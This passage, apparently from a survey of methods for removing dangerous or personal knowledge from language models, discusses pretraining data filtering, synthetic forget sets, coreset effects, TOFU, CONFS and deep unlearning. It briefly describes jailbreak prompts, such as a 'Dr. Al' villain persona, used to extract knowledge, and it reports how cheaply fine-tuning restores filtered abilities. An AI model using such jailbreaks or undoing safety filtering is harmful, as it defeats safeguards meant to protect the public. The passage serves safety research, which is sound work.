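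O'Brien and colleagues set the classifier's threshold at 0.0105, so an estimated probability of just over 1% was enough to remove a document. With a threshold of 0.5, the two-stage filter would have removed 2.02% of the second collection instead of about 5%, and only 0.94% of the main one. The term list alone removed about 34.5 million documents from the main collection. If 0.5% of that collection was in scope, more than 32 million of those removals were mistakes, but nobody knows the true share.

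Counting documents also ignores the differences between them. Wrong removals cluster around the target topic, so a loss of 2% overall could include a large part of the web's material on vaccines or the pandemic. Among the documents the filter misses, a few detailed laboratory protocols may teach a model more than a hundred thousand news stories about an outbreak. Even a small remainder can matter, as it did for the backdoor in the image classifiers.

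### Written rules and labelled examples

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic compared six ways to recognise harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, each defining the target differently. In one, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet written rules and asked it to flag violations. In another, they trained a much smaller model on labelled examples. A third searched for names from a list. A fourth compared how well two models predicted a document, one of them specialised in harmful text, which is close to Eldan and Russinovich's use of a reinforced model.

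Claude with the written rules did best on test documents, with an F1 score of 0.96 against 0.94 for the small model. F1 combines the share of harmful documents caught with the share of flagged documents that are harmful, and 1 is perfect. Chen and colleagues scanned the whole collection with the small model because using Claude would have cost too much, and they tried adding Claude as a second step. Models trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on WMDP than models trained on unfiltered data.

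The test documents probably misled them, because Claude had written those as answers to exam questions and real web pages look different. Chen and colleagues also suggest that harm is too nuanced to specify in a simple prompt, whereas a model can learn some of the nuance from examples. This is awkward for anyone who has to approve a filter, such as a regulator, because the filter that worked relied on patterns learned from labelled text rather than on written rules they could read and discuss.

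Filtering with the small model alone, at a threshold of 0.939, lowered the WMDP score from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on ordinary tests. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction, measuring scores from the 25% expected from guessing. The unfiltered model scored less than nine points above guessing, so the experiment gives little evidence about models that know the subject well.

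Most developers disclose less than this. O'Brien and colleagues found that several companies mentioned filtering harmful content in 2025, but none gave precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists personal data and "not safe for work" material among what the model's developers filter out, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms to future work.

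### Removing words instead of documents

A page about sweet potatoes may contain one sentence about vaccines, and a document-level filter has to keep or discard the whole page. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead removed individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their document classifier flagged 18% of a large collection of educational web pages, but only half of the tokens in the flagged pages were medical.

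Rathi and Radford tried two forms of token filtering. One lets the model read medical tokens as context but never trains it to predict them. The other also replaces them with a placeholder. With placeholders, their largest model, at 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents was equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams and became slightly worse at biology. When asked how adults get botulism, one of them listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

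Finer filtering separates topics more precisely, but someone still has to decide which topics to remove. Rathi and Radford based their definition of medicine mostly on the topics in the exams they used for testing. It includes virology, neurology and human physiology but excludes psychiatry, epidemiology, pregnancy and childcare. This is reasonable for an experiment because the filter and the test then match. But the model could still discuss antidepressants, which a hospital that asked for a model without medical knowledge would not expect.

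Rathi and Radford also varied the threshold, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. A very low threshold removes nearly all the medical text but only part of the rest, and a large enough model can learn the other subjects from what remains. A low threshold therefore does less harm to a larger model's other knowledge, though the low thresholds reduced performance on everything to some degree. When they flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective.

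### Knowledge from elsewhere

The 100,000 missed documents in the invented example are mistakes, and a better classifier would find some of them. School chemistry is different, because even a perfect classifier would label it harmless. Rathi and Radford describe the general problem. Their classifier detects text that contains medical knowledge, but the aim is to remove text that gives the model medical ability, and some of that text may contain no medical knowledge. They suggest instead measuring each passage's influence on the finished model, which would define the target by its effects but would still require a test for the ability.

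Users can also supply what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on abstracts of the forget papers, and the filtered models answered well when the abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination worked when the researchers both trained the model on the subject and gave it the abstract. A model with a search tool can find such passages itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company that keeps its weights private could make use of this weakness by giving approved users access to a library of the missing material, while leaving the model unchanged for everyone else.

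More recent results are less encouraging for models with published weights than the 10,000 steps suggest. *DETER* (2026) reports that filtering medical text out of the training data of a model with about a billion weights lost its effect after the model was trained on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, judged by how well it predicted such text. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because O'Brien and colleagues measured exam answers, and a model may learn a field's vocabulary and style long before its facts.

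Further training can undo filtering even when the material to remove is unusually easy to identify. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences. It is much easier to tell whether a protein comes from a virus than whether a web page would help a weapon maker. The models became worse at tasks involving viral proteins, especially those of viruses that infect humans, and largely kept their performance on others. Training on sequences from the removed families restored the lost ability. With the largest models, this took about $80 of computing. AISI, the British government institute behind the study, writes in its summary, *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), that developers have sometimes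 cited filtering as a reason they could safely publish a model's weights.

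## Forget sets written by a language model from the name of a topic

A language model can write new documents instead of sorting existing ones as a filter does, so an operator who wants a subject removed might need to supply only its name. *RWKU* (2024), a benchmark about real people, gives the unlearning algorithm the name of the target and the model to be changed, which can write its own forget set. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* extends the idea to whole fields of knowledge. The operator types a word such as "biosecurity", and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, writes a textbook about it.

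### A textbook in three steps

The prompt tells GPT-4o-mini that it is a scholar with more than 20 years of experience in the field. It then works as follows.

1. It names ten subdomains of the field.
2. For each subdomain, it writes 20 bullet points for each of four audiences: elementary school pupils, high school pupils, undergraduates and PhD students. This produces 800 bullet points.
3. It writes five chapters on each bullet point, or 4,000 in all.

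A program splits the chapters into sentences and keeps the 20,000 longest as the forget set. The intermediate steps are meant to add variety, because a model that writes thousands of chapters about biosecurity without them repeats itself.

The researchers compared the textbook with the documents that Li and colleagues had collected for the WMDP exam, and with a plain list of facts written by GPT-4o-mini. They used two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and three unlearning methods: RMU, representation rerouting (RR, the technique behind circuit breaking) and ELM. Their score is

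utility = ½ × (percentage fall in the exam score) − ½ × (average percentage fall on three general tests).

With RMU and the experts' documents, for example, Mistral's biosecurity score fell by 54%, from 67.5% to 30.9%, and its general scores fell by 5%. This gives a utility of 24.5. If the biosecurity score had fallen to the level of guessing and the general scores had not changed, the utility would have been about 31.5.

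| Model and method | Biosecurity: experts / textbook / list | Cybersecurity: experts / textbook / list |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, RMU | 24.5 / 22.4 / 13.7 | 19.7 / 19.5 / 22.1 |
| Mistral, RR | 29.4 / 21.5 / 19.2 | 2.0 / 20.3 / 18.7 |
| Mistral, ELM | 18.8 / 13.5 / 8.4 | 13.9 / 14.7 / 9.1 |
| Llama, RMU | 28.4 / 15.5 / 0.0 | 18.1 / 17.3 / 4.1 |
| Llama, RR | 26.3 / 21.4 / 2.8 | 22.9 / 22.6 / 18.2 |
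| Llama, ELM | 7.4 / 12.6 / 8.0 | 13.5 / 9.8 / 12.5 |
| Average | 22.4 / 17.8 / 8.7 | 15.0 / 17.3 / 14.1 |

The textbook is clearly better than the list in biosecurity, though it usually falls short of the experts' documents. Its lead over those documents in cybersecurity comes from one run, in which they reduced Mistral's score on school mathematics from 50% to 4%. For Harry Potter, the textbook averaged 28.1 and excerpts from the novels averaged 15.9. The true gap may be smaller, because some of the published figures contradict each other. One run with the excerpts has a reported loss of 38% on general tests, but the three test scores printed beside it fell by only about 3%.

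A fourth forget set, made up of existing papers and web text, did worse than the textbook in both fields. But its text was filtered for "Biology" and "Computer Science", which are far broader than the targets. With RR, this set reduced Mistral's college biology score from 73% to 25%, as one would expect from a forget set about biology.

The method needs only a topic's name to write the forget set, but these results also relied on the expert-written WMDP exam. For every combination, the researchers tried many settings and kept the three with the highest utility, which depends on that exam. An operator with a new subject and no exam would have to choose the settings some other way.

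### What "biosecurity" covers

Biosecurity is the work of protecting people, animals and crops from dangerous organisms. Li and colleagues wanted to remove what an attacker would need to know, but the topic name given to GPT-4o-mini, "biosecurity", refers to the defence. One sample passage from the textbook it generated recommends involving indigenous peoples in governing biosecurity. Another, written for children, says that tea is a big part of daily life in many Asian cultures.

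The researchers checked relevance by showing pairs of passages to two other language models and asking which passage was more relevant to the domain. The models chose the textbook in most comparisons, including those with the experts' biology papers. But their choices were also based on the domain's name, and a page about governance arguably fits the word "biosecurity" better than a laboratory paper on a virus.

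How far the forgetting spread to neighbouring subjects depended on the model as well as the forget set. With RR, the textbook reduced Mistral's college biology score from 73% to 57%, while the experts' documents reduced it only to 70%. For Llama, which started at 74%, the score was 73% after the textbook and 58% after the experts' documents.

The utility score can also favor the wrong set. In cybersecurity, again with Mistral and RR, the simple list left the model with 52% on ordinary computer security, compared with 34% for the textbook. The textbook still got the higher utility, mostly because it reduced the exam score to 23.9% while the list reduced it to 24.9%, though both scores are equivalent to guessing.

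Removing the intermediate steps made the text more repetitive in every field. Average utility fell from 17.8 to 14.2 in biosecurity and from 28.1 to 21.7 for Harry Potter, but hardly changed in cybersecurity. Diversity may therefore help, but not reliably. Higher diversity also doesn't always mean useful variety, since adding an irrelevant passage about tea to a set of texts about viruses would increase it too.

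### The real and the ideal forget set

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Domains to Instances*, ask what a forget set ought to contain. Their real forget set consists of the texts in the training data D that match the request. For a whole domain such as Harry Potter, this corresponds to what Triantafillou and colleagues call S_full. The ideal forget set adds texts that carry the same information but were never in the training data:

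ideal = real ∪ {x′ not in D : x′ ~ x for some x in real}

The sign ~ means semantic equivalence, which Xu and colleagues define to include paraphrases and logical consequences. They add these texts because a model that has forgotten a sentence may still answer a reworded question about it.

For a domain, they use a function that assigns each text to a subject, and the real set is every text assigned to the requested subject. For a single statement, such as their example "Ron is 16 years old", the real set contains only exact copies. The other sentences in this table are invented.

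| Text | In the training data | Real set | Ideal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ron is 16 years old." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Ron's age is sixteen." | No | No | Yes |
| "Ron has turned sixteen." | Yes | No | Meant to be, but the formula excludes it |
| "Ron is a teenager." | No | No | Yes, if consequences count |
| "Ron is a year older than Ginny." | Yes | No | No |
| "Ginny is 15." | Yes | No | No |

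Retraining a model without the real set removes one sentence from its training data, but the model can still learn Ron's age from the third. The formula also leaves the third sentence out of the ideal set, because it is not an exact copy and the added part covers only texts outside the training data. This is surely an oversight, since Xu and colleagues want the ideal set to cover paraphrases.

It is unclear whether the request covers the fourth sentence, which follows from Ron's being 16 but doesn't give his exact age. A person who wants the exact age forgotten may not mind if the model knows that Ron is a teenager. A definition that considers sentences one at a time can't settle whether to include the last two, because they imply Ron's age only when combined. If the forget set includes them, the model also loses Ginny's age, which nobody asked it to forget. If it leaves them out, the model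 can still work out that Ron is 16.

The ideal set can't have its own reference model retrained without it, because you can't remove text from the training data that was never there. Xu and colleagues accept this and call retraining without the real set the most feasible standard.

### Writing until diversity stops growing

To approximate the ideal set, Xu and colleagues' program, BiForget, has the model that must forget write the text itself. For a domain, the model lists characters, objects or concepts, such as the Elder Wand, and then answers prompts about each one. After every batch, the program measures

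diversity = average over all pairs of texts of [1 − cos(h(x), h(x′))],

where h(x) is a list of numbers that a smaller language model uses to represent the meaning of text x. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, so similar texts add little. The program stops this stage once a new batch changes the average by less than 0.001.

To draw out material that ordinary prompts miss, it then uses 1,000 jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get round a model's safety training. It also has the model write 1,000 question-and-answer pairs and keeps those to which the model assigns unusually high probability, a sign of memorization. When the target is a single statement, the model only rephrases it, and the paraphrases are so alike that diversity levels off almost immediately.

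The stopping rule can end the search too early. Suppose 5,000 passages have an average distance of 0.50. In the next batch of 100, 95 resemble the earlier ones and five are about something new, at a distance of 0.90 from everything else. The average rises by only about 0.0008, so the program stops just as a new part of the subject appears. The more passages there are, the less any batch can move the average. A flat curve therefore means that the prompts have stopped changing the mixture much, even though the passages may not yet cover the domain.

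Xu and colleagues tested the result on Llama 3 8B, which scored 71.1% on biosecurity and 47.2% on cybersecurity before unlearning. OBLIVIATE is their own earlier unlearning method.

| Method | Experts' documents, biosecurity / cybersecurity | Textbook | BiForget |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.4% / 26.3% | 33.0% / 27.2% | 26.5% / 28.6% |
| ELM | 32.2% / 27.1% | 60.2% / 45.3% | 29.3% / 33.9% |
| OBLIVIATE | 32.1% / 25.7% | 59.2% / 28.0% | 24.4% / 26.5% |

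BiForget lowered the biosecurity score most with every method, and the experts' documents lowered the cybersecurity score most. The textbook's results are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. With RMU, Llama scored 49.2% on biosecurity in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* and 33.0% here, while with ELM it scored 45.0% and 60.2%. Since two research groups got scores more than 15 points apart with the same kind of set, method and model, a lead of two or three points is weak evidence that one set is better than another.

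On the Harry Potter part of MUSE, all three forget sets removed far too much. With a version of NPO that also protects general ability, the score on questions about the fan encyclopedia was 20.8 after BiForget, 14.5 after the novels and 9.3 after the textbook, compared with 74.5 for the reference model. BiForget's set had half as much text as the novels and a fifth as much as the textbook, so if each run passed through its whole set, some of BiForget's advantage may come from less training.

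Xu and colleagues measure a set's relevance by the distance between the embeddings of its passages and of the domain's name. BiForget's text rates as much more relevant to Harry Potter than the novels do, with a distance of 14.9 against 36.4. A summary that keeps mentioning Harry Potter will be closer to his name than a scene in which someone shouts down a telephone. But in MUSE, the model has to forget the scenes and keep the encyclopedia, so this measure favours text that resembles what the model should keep.

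Rephrasing single statements improved results on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. One of its scores, from 0 to 1, indicates how closely the model resembles one never trained on these authors. On the smallest forget set, this score rose from 0.08 to 0.92 with OBLIVIATE, but by no more than 0.13 with the other four methods. On the largest set, it rose by only 0.01 with OBLIVIATE.

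### Thirty documents instead of 600

The experts' documents are themselves largely redundant. Li and colleagues collected thousands of articles, but RMU used only the first 600 in each field. In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) treated those 600 articles as the full forget set and tested random subsets of it. A coreset is a subset that works as well as the full set. The results below are for RMU on the Zephyr model.

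| Documents used | Passes through them | WMDP biosecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.7% | 58.5% |
| 600 | 1 | 30.5% | 57.5% |
| 60 | 10 | 27.6% | 56.7% |
| 30 | 20 | 28.0% | 56.7% |

Even six documents did about as well, after more than 70 passes. The number of passes grows as the set shrinks, so the algorithm processes 600 documents in every row, counting repeats, and only the number of distinct documents changes. Pal and colleagues found the same effect with NPO, in cybersecurity and on MUSE. Three selection methods more sophisticated than a random draw rarely beat it. *GRACE* (2026) also reports that the choice of examples barely changes how much a model forgets, though it matters more for what the model keeps.

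Pal and colleagues attribute the effect to keywords. They asked OpenAI's o1 model to pick out every word in the documents related to chemistry, biology or disease, which should have included "measles" as well as the names of weapons. They then ran RMU on those words alone, and after 300 passes this produced most of the usual drop in the exam score. A random 5% of the documents contained about 14% of these keywords.

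Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, damaged the documents instead. The exam score after RMU was 32.3% with the intact documents, 33.8% when 30% of the text was masked at random, and 31.4% when a language model rewrote the documents. More than 93% of the wrong answers fell on the same questions, which suggests that the damaged sets removed the same knowledge. However, a model that had lost the subject and kept choosing the same answer letter would show a similar overlap.

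These results make it doubtful that the algorithm learns the limits of its target from the forget set. In the Ines Varga example, every extra labelled passage halved the number of possible targets. An algorithm that used labels this way would learn much more from 600 documents than from six. RMU seems to need only enough text to identify the general subject, and the model's existing associations then determine how far the effect spreads.

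In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) found something similar inside Llama 3.1 when they looked for the patterns of activity that vary most across the biosecurity forget set. The strongest patterns correspond to broad words such as "virus" and "RNA" and to common English words such as "the", and are also active on text whose content the model should retain. Weaker patterns carry more specific content, such as particular laboratory techniques. Ordinary unlearning methods concentrate on the strong patterns, which helps explain why a handful of documents is enough and why RMU damages virology.

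The exam may also be too insensitive to detect what a larger forget set adds. Pal and colleagues suspect that current benchmarks are easier than real requests because the examples in the benchmarks are so closely related. Forgetting may also be less durable when fewer examples are used. When they trained models further on school mathematics, the forgotten biology sometimes came back faster in those that had used a small forget set.

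If, as the coreset effect suggests, almost any text full of biological terms lowers the exam score, then a low score after unlearning with the textbook is weak evidence that GPT-4o-mini described the right subject. The textbook could have included the tea and the indigenous peoples and still lowered the score, as long as enough of its other sentences mentioned viruses.

Some researchers have instead made synthetic sets narrower. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to write 20 simple sentences for each of several hundred WMDP questions, all restating the fact that the question tests. Leaving out unnecessary text greatly reduced the damage to other abilities. Sondej and colleagues later used only three such texts per question. These sets are more precise because they are based on exam questions, so they can't help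 an operator who has only the name of a topic.

### What the writer has to know

The model that writes the forget set also determines what belongs to the subject. GPT-4o-mini listed ten parts of biosecurity and gave each the same number of chapters, though they are unlikely to be equally useful to an attacker. *Reveal and Release* (2025) searches for prompts that draw relevant and varied text out of a model, but it explicitly assumes that a measure of relevance, such as a toxicity score, already exists. A synthetic set of this kind is easier to check than a collection of papers, because a specialist could read the ten headings and 800 bullet points in an afternoon and strike out whatever doesn't belong before the model writes any chapters.

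Xu and colleagues argue that the forget set is best generated by the model that has to forget, because its text should be closest to what it learned. They prove that the error in the direction of training is at most a constant times the distance between the synthetic texts and the true forget set. They assume without proof that the model's own texts are closer to the true set, and their argument also requires that set to be clearly separable from everything else. In their test on Harry Potter, the target model produced more relevant text than two other models, but its makers had trained it specially on the novels.

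*LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* reports less favourable results. With RR, Mistral forgot more biosecurity when the textbook was its own, scoring 27% on the exam compared with 32% for GPT-4o-mini's textbook. Llama forgot least with its own textbook, scoring 53%, compared with 38% for GPT-4o-mini's and 45% for Mistral's. Llama had originally scored higher than Mistral on the exam, so its textbook probably didn't fail because Llama lacked knowledge of the subject. The textbook also worked poorly on Mistral, which suggests that the quality of the writing mattered more than whether a model had written its own textbook.

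Xu and colleagues attribute BiForget's weaker results in cybersecurity to Llama's limited knowledge of the subject, and their samples from that field include a definition of phishing, which is common knowledge. Forcing a model to reveal more can also make it invent material. One of their jailbreak prompts casts the model as a villain called Dr. Al, and the resulting forget set has Harry Potter negotiating a contract with Dr. Al and a biosecurity passage in which the villain laughs and plans to take over the world. Sets about individuals can contain invented material too. In *Confess What You Know* (2026), checking for it cut one set from 757 question-and-answer pairs to 300 and brought the set closer to the facts.

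A forget set that covered the dangerous part of biology would need a writer that has that knowledge and would write it down. The result would be the manual that Li and colleagues took care not to publish. Much of the textbook dataset is harmless, which is partly why it could be released, but this also makes it a less accurate description of the target.

*Exclusive Unlearning* (Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) asks the operator to specify only what the model should keep, such as 52,000 medical instructions with their answers, so the dangerous material doesn't have to be described. The model generates text of every kind, and training pushes its predictions on that text towards giving every word the same probability. This cut the success rate of jailbreak prompts against a small Llama model from about 52% to less than 1%, while the model's average score on four medical tests fell only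 from 36.7% to 36.1%.

Sasaki and colleagues recommend this for models with one narrow task, not for general assistants, because it also erases harmless knowledge. The operator still has to decide where the subject ends, and a good medical retain set would keep some knowledge that a poisoner could use.

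## Facts about a person

A request to forget a person can be hard to specify accurately, even though it seems narrower than a request to forget a subject like biosecurity. The person can list the facts they want removed, but they can't see which of those facts the model learned or what else it learned about them. Someone who lists their birthday, home town and employer may name two facts the model never learned and leave out a lawsuit it can describe in detail.

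### Two hundred invented authors

Researchers have the same difficulty with real people, because they rarely know what a model's training data said about anyone. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) invented people. They had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictional authors, covering birthplaces, parents' jobs, prizes and books. In a first attempt, most of the authors were born between 1970 and 1980, and many of their books had "shadows" or "tides" in the title, so the researchers chose such details in advance. They then fine-tuned language models on all 4,000 pairs. The task is to make a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors and keep the rest. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models.

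The model learns about these authors only from the fine-tuning data, so building a retrained reference takes just another round of fine-tuning without the authors to be forgotten. To compare the reference with an unlearned model, Maini and colleagues calculate a ratio for each question, adjusting the probabilities for the length of the answers:

truth ratio = (average probability of five wrong answers) / (probability of the right answer, reworded)

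One question is which genre Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in. The right answer is historical fiction, and one wrong answer is romance. To use invented figures, a model that remembers her might give the wrong answers an average probability of 0.2 and the right one 0.8, a ratio of 0.25. A model never trained on text about her might have a ratio close to 1. A statistical test compares the two models' ratios across all the questions about the forgotten authors. Its p-value, which runs from 0 to 1, is the "forget quality". A low value means the test easily distinguishes the two models.

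The four methods in the original experiments all did badly. When a model had to forget two authors, no method reached a forget quality of 0.05, the usual threshold for such tests. When it had to forget more authors, some methods scored well but left the model unusable. One unlearned model answered a question about an author's plans by repeating the word "running".

A high score doesn't prove forgetting either. The test compares the overall distribution of the ratios, so a model can match the reference and still favour the right answer to particular questions. A Microsoft Research study, described in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), found high rates of recovered facts alongside high forget-quality scores. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports recovery rates of up to 84.3%.

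TOFU also makes the task easier by giving the algorithm an exact forget set. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that with a real request, someone would first have to find that set.

### Requests that don't match the model's knowledge

*Confess What You Know*, from September 2026, tests what happens without an exact forget set. The researchers chose 20 of TOFU's authors as targets and sorted 15 of the questions about each into three groups of five:

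- facts the model learned that are in the request
- facts the model learned that the request leaves out
- facts the model never saw that are in the request

They trained Llama-2-7B on the first two groups and on all 20 questions about each of the other 180 authors. They then ran gradient ascent on two requests, an incomplete one that contained only the first group and an over-broad one that added the facts the model had never seen. The table gives the average probability of the right answer before unlearning and after 60 steps.

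| Facts | Before | Incomplete request | Over-broad request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Known but left out | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| About the other 180 authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

After the incomplete request, the model assigned the omitted facts only slightly lower probability than facts about authors it had not been asked to forget, so their decline was mostly due to general damage to the model. In Triantafillou and colleagues' terms, gradient ascent came closer to untraining the five listed facts than to unlearning the person.

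Almost the opposite happened with biosecurity, where a few documents were enough to lower a model's score on the whole subject. The algorithms and tests differ, but the targets do too. Passages about viruses share a large vocabulary, while a person's birthplace and prizes may have little in common except the person's name.

The over-broad request did more damage to facts about everyone else, although it made the model forget the requested facts about as thoroughly. A single step of gradient ascent helps explain this. If g_F is the gradient for the forget set and g_R the gradient for the facts to keep, a step of size η adds η × g_F to the weights, and the loss on the facts to keep rises by roughly

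η × ⟨g_F, g_R⟩.

The brackets mean that one multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. When half of the forget set is known and half unknown, this becomes

½η × ⟨g_known, g_R⟩ + ½η × ⟨g_unknown, g_R⟩.

Suppose a model has two weights, one that matters mainly for facts about the target and one that matters for facts about people in general. With invented numbers, g_R is (0.1, 1.0), g_known is (1.0, 0.1) and g_unknown is (0.2, 1.5). The dot product of g_R and g_known is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, and that of g_R and g_unknown is 0.02 + 1.5 = 1.52. The unknown facts then cause almost 90% of the damage without making the model forget anything.

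The researchers calculated both terms throughout unlearning and found that the second was much larger. They argue that gradient ascent on a known fact has something specific to erase, so its changes overlap little with what the model needs for other facts, whereas on an unknown fact it has nothing to erase and changes weights that many other facts depend on.

The size of the gradient probably adds to the effect. For a word with probability p, the loss changes with that word's score at a rate of 1 − p, which is 0.01 for a word with a probability of 99% and 0.95 for one with a probability of 5%. Gradient ascent therefore starts by changing the model most on the words to which it assigns the lowest probability.

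The harm looks smaller in the answers the model wrote. On questions about the other 180 authors, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones was 0.640 after the incomplete request and 0.609 after the over-broad one, where 1 means that the model reproduced the whole correct answer. The unknown facts greatly reduced the model's confidence in what it had learned, but they changed its written answers only a little more than the incomplete request did.

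### Asking the model first

The researchers' remedy is to find out what the model knows before building the forget set. Their method, CONFS, needs only the person's name.

1. It asks the model five times to recall everything about the person.
2. GPT-4o breaks the replies into single facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Hsiao Yun-Hwa, birth city, Taipei".
3. If a fact mentions something with details of its own, such as a book, CONFS asks the model for those details, such as the year of publication.
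4. GPT-4o turns each fact into one or two questions with short answers.
5. The model answers each question five more times. A second model estimates how likely these answers are to contradict the original one, and CONFS drops the question if the average is 70% or more.

The whole process takes about four minutes per person. To test it, the researchers compared its forget set for 20 TOFU authors with the 400 question-and-answer pairs the model had learned about them. They also tested pairs a model recalled freely and a set built with the method from RWKU, the benchmark about real people. The last column shows how much the loss on facts about other authors rose from 0.45 after unlearning.

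| Forget set | Pairs | Share of the 400 recovered | Share of pairs that match one of the 400 | Rise in loss on other authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free recall | 392 | 17.7% | 9.4% | 3.53 |
| RWKU's method | 4,000 | 15.8% | 25.8% | 0.31 |
| CONFS | 300 | 37.8% | 43.0% | 0.11 |

The damage falls as the sets become more accurate, as the gradient argument predicts. CONFS still recovered fewer than two-fifths of the learned pairs, though the count is strict. For example, one TOFU answer gives Rajeev Majumdar's full name and says he was born in Dhaka, Bangladesh. CONFS had separate questions linking him to Dhaka and to Bangladesh, but the judge counted the original pair as missing. For more than half of the missing pairs, the CONFS set contained at least part of the answer.

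Another result fits the theory less well. With gradient ascent, the true forget set harmed both groups almost equally, reducing the average probability of right answers to 0.303 for the forgotten authors and 0.331 for the others. CONFS's set reduced them to 0.372 and 0.621. If only a match with the model's knowledge mattered, the true set should have done the least damage. The form of the answers may explain this. TOFU's answers are full sentences in a similar style for every author, so making some of them less likely may disrupt that style everywhere, while CONFS's answers are often a single word.

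The benefit was also small for real people. For ten public figures from RWKU, gradient ascent lowered the score on direct questions from 0.521 to 0.065 with the benchmark's own forget set and to 0.060 with CONFS's. CONFS made a clear difference only when the researchers trained the model to refuse; the score was then 0.525 with the benchmark's set and 0.368 with CONFS's.

CONFS counts a statement as known if the model repeats it consistently, whether or not it is true. This suits someone who wants a model to stop repeating a false accusation. But if several people share a name, a prompt that contains only the name doesn't identify which of them made the request. This problem doesn't arise with TOFU's invented authors.

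### One person in a shared document

Sometimes the company has, instead of a list of facts, a document about the person that also covers other people and places. Liu and colleagues use the Wikipedia page on Wilhelm Wattenbach, a German historian born in Rantzau, Holstein, in 1819. A model made to forget him should no longer give his birthplace, but it should still answer correctly that Rantzau is in Holstein. Gradient ascent on the page would make the model less likely to produce either fact, because it targets the whole page.

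Their method develops Eldan and Russinovich's idea of replacing names. At each point in the document, it works as follows.

1. Replace Wattenbach's name with another person's, such as Paul Marston, and leave everything else unchanged.
2. Have the original model predict the next word, with an instruction to use what it knows about the other person.
3. Move any probability the model gives to "Marston" back to "Wattenbach", so that the new model won't suddenly change the subject to Marston.

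Liu and colleagues repeat this with 20 names, average the predictions and train the model to match them. They describe the average as

p(next word | text, without knowledge of him) = sum over e of p(next word | text, e) × p(e),

where e is one possible set of facts about Wattenbach. His real life is one such set, and the lives of other people supply the rest. Suppose the original model gives "Rantzau" a probability of 0.60 after "Wattenbach was born in 1819 in the town of". With three other names, it might give "Rantzau" 0.01, 0.00 and 0.02. The new model then learns to give it 0.01 and to spread the remaining probability over other towns. The method never replaces the name "Rantzau", so a sentence about the town itself mostly trains the model to keep its old predictions.

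To test this, Liu and colleagues chose 100 lesser-known people with Wikipedia pages. They wrote 476 questions about those people, 1,826 about other subjects linked from their pages and 493 about celebrities. TOFU has no equivalent of the questions about linked subjects, because its documents don't separate facts about an author from facts about the places and people in the author's life. The method did well on all five of their criteria, including keeping unrelated knowledge and resisting two kinds of hostile prompt. Each earlier method failed at least one of the five.

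For more than 90% of questions about the forgotten people, the model replied that the information was unavailable, although it wasn't trained on such replies. Averaging over several names seems to cause this. With 20 names, no town stands out as Wattenbach's birthplace, so "I don't know" becomes a likely answer. With only one name, the model makes up facts more often.

But on TOFU, using a single name produced a model closer to the retrained reference. That reference also tends to give confident guesses about authors who were not in its training data. An operator therefore has to decide whether the model should respond that it doesn't know or behave as if it had never been trained on the data. Most people who ask a company to forget them would probably prefer the first, since a confident guess could attribute a stranger's history to them.

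The method has limits that matter for real requests. Liu and colleagues excluded very famous people because facts about them appear in too many documents. They also assume that a sentence names the person before the fact, as most sentences on a Wikipedia page do. Sentences in the reverse order, such as "Germany is the birth country of Wattenbach", need separate treatment. Their questions about other subjects avoid anything that depends on knowing about the forgotten person, so they don't test facts that involve both that person and someone else, such as a marriage.

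### Facts that follow from other facts

Shared facts also make it possible to reconstruct what a model has forgotten. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) considers a fact deeply unlearned only if it can't be derived from the model's remaining facts by a stated set of rules. The following example adds one fact to the paper's example.

| Number | Fact |
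|---|---|
| 1 | Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross (the target) |
| 2 | Wyatt's mother is Camila |
| 3 | Camila's husband is Xavier Ross |
| 4 | Wyatt's father is Xavier |

Suppose an operator wants a model to forget that someone is Camila's child. That fact can be inferred if Camila is the person's mother, or if the person's father is Camila's husband. Deleting the target fact alone leaves both ways to infer it. To block both, the operator also has to delete the fact about the mother and either the fact about the father or the fact about Camila's husband. Either choice gives a minimal set, because restoring any deleted fact would make the target available again.

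Wu and colleagues use minimal sets to score unlearning methods. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, calculated with the minimal set that gives the highest share. Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the model still knows. A method that removed only facts 1 and 2 would have a recall of two-thirds and an accuracy of 100%.

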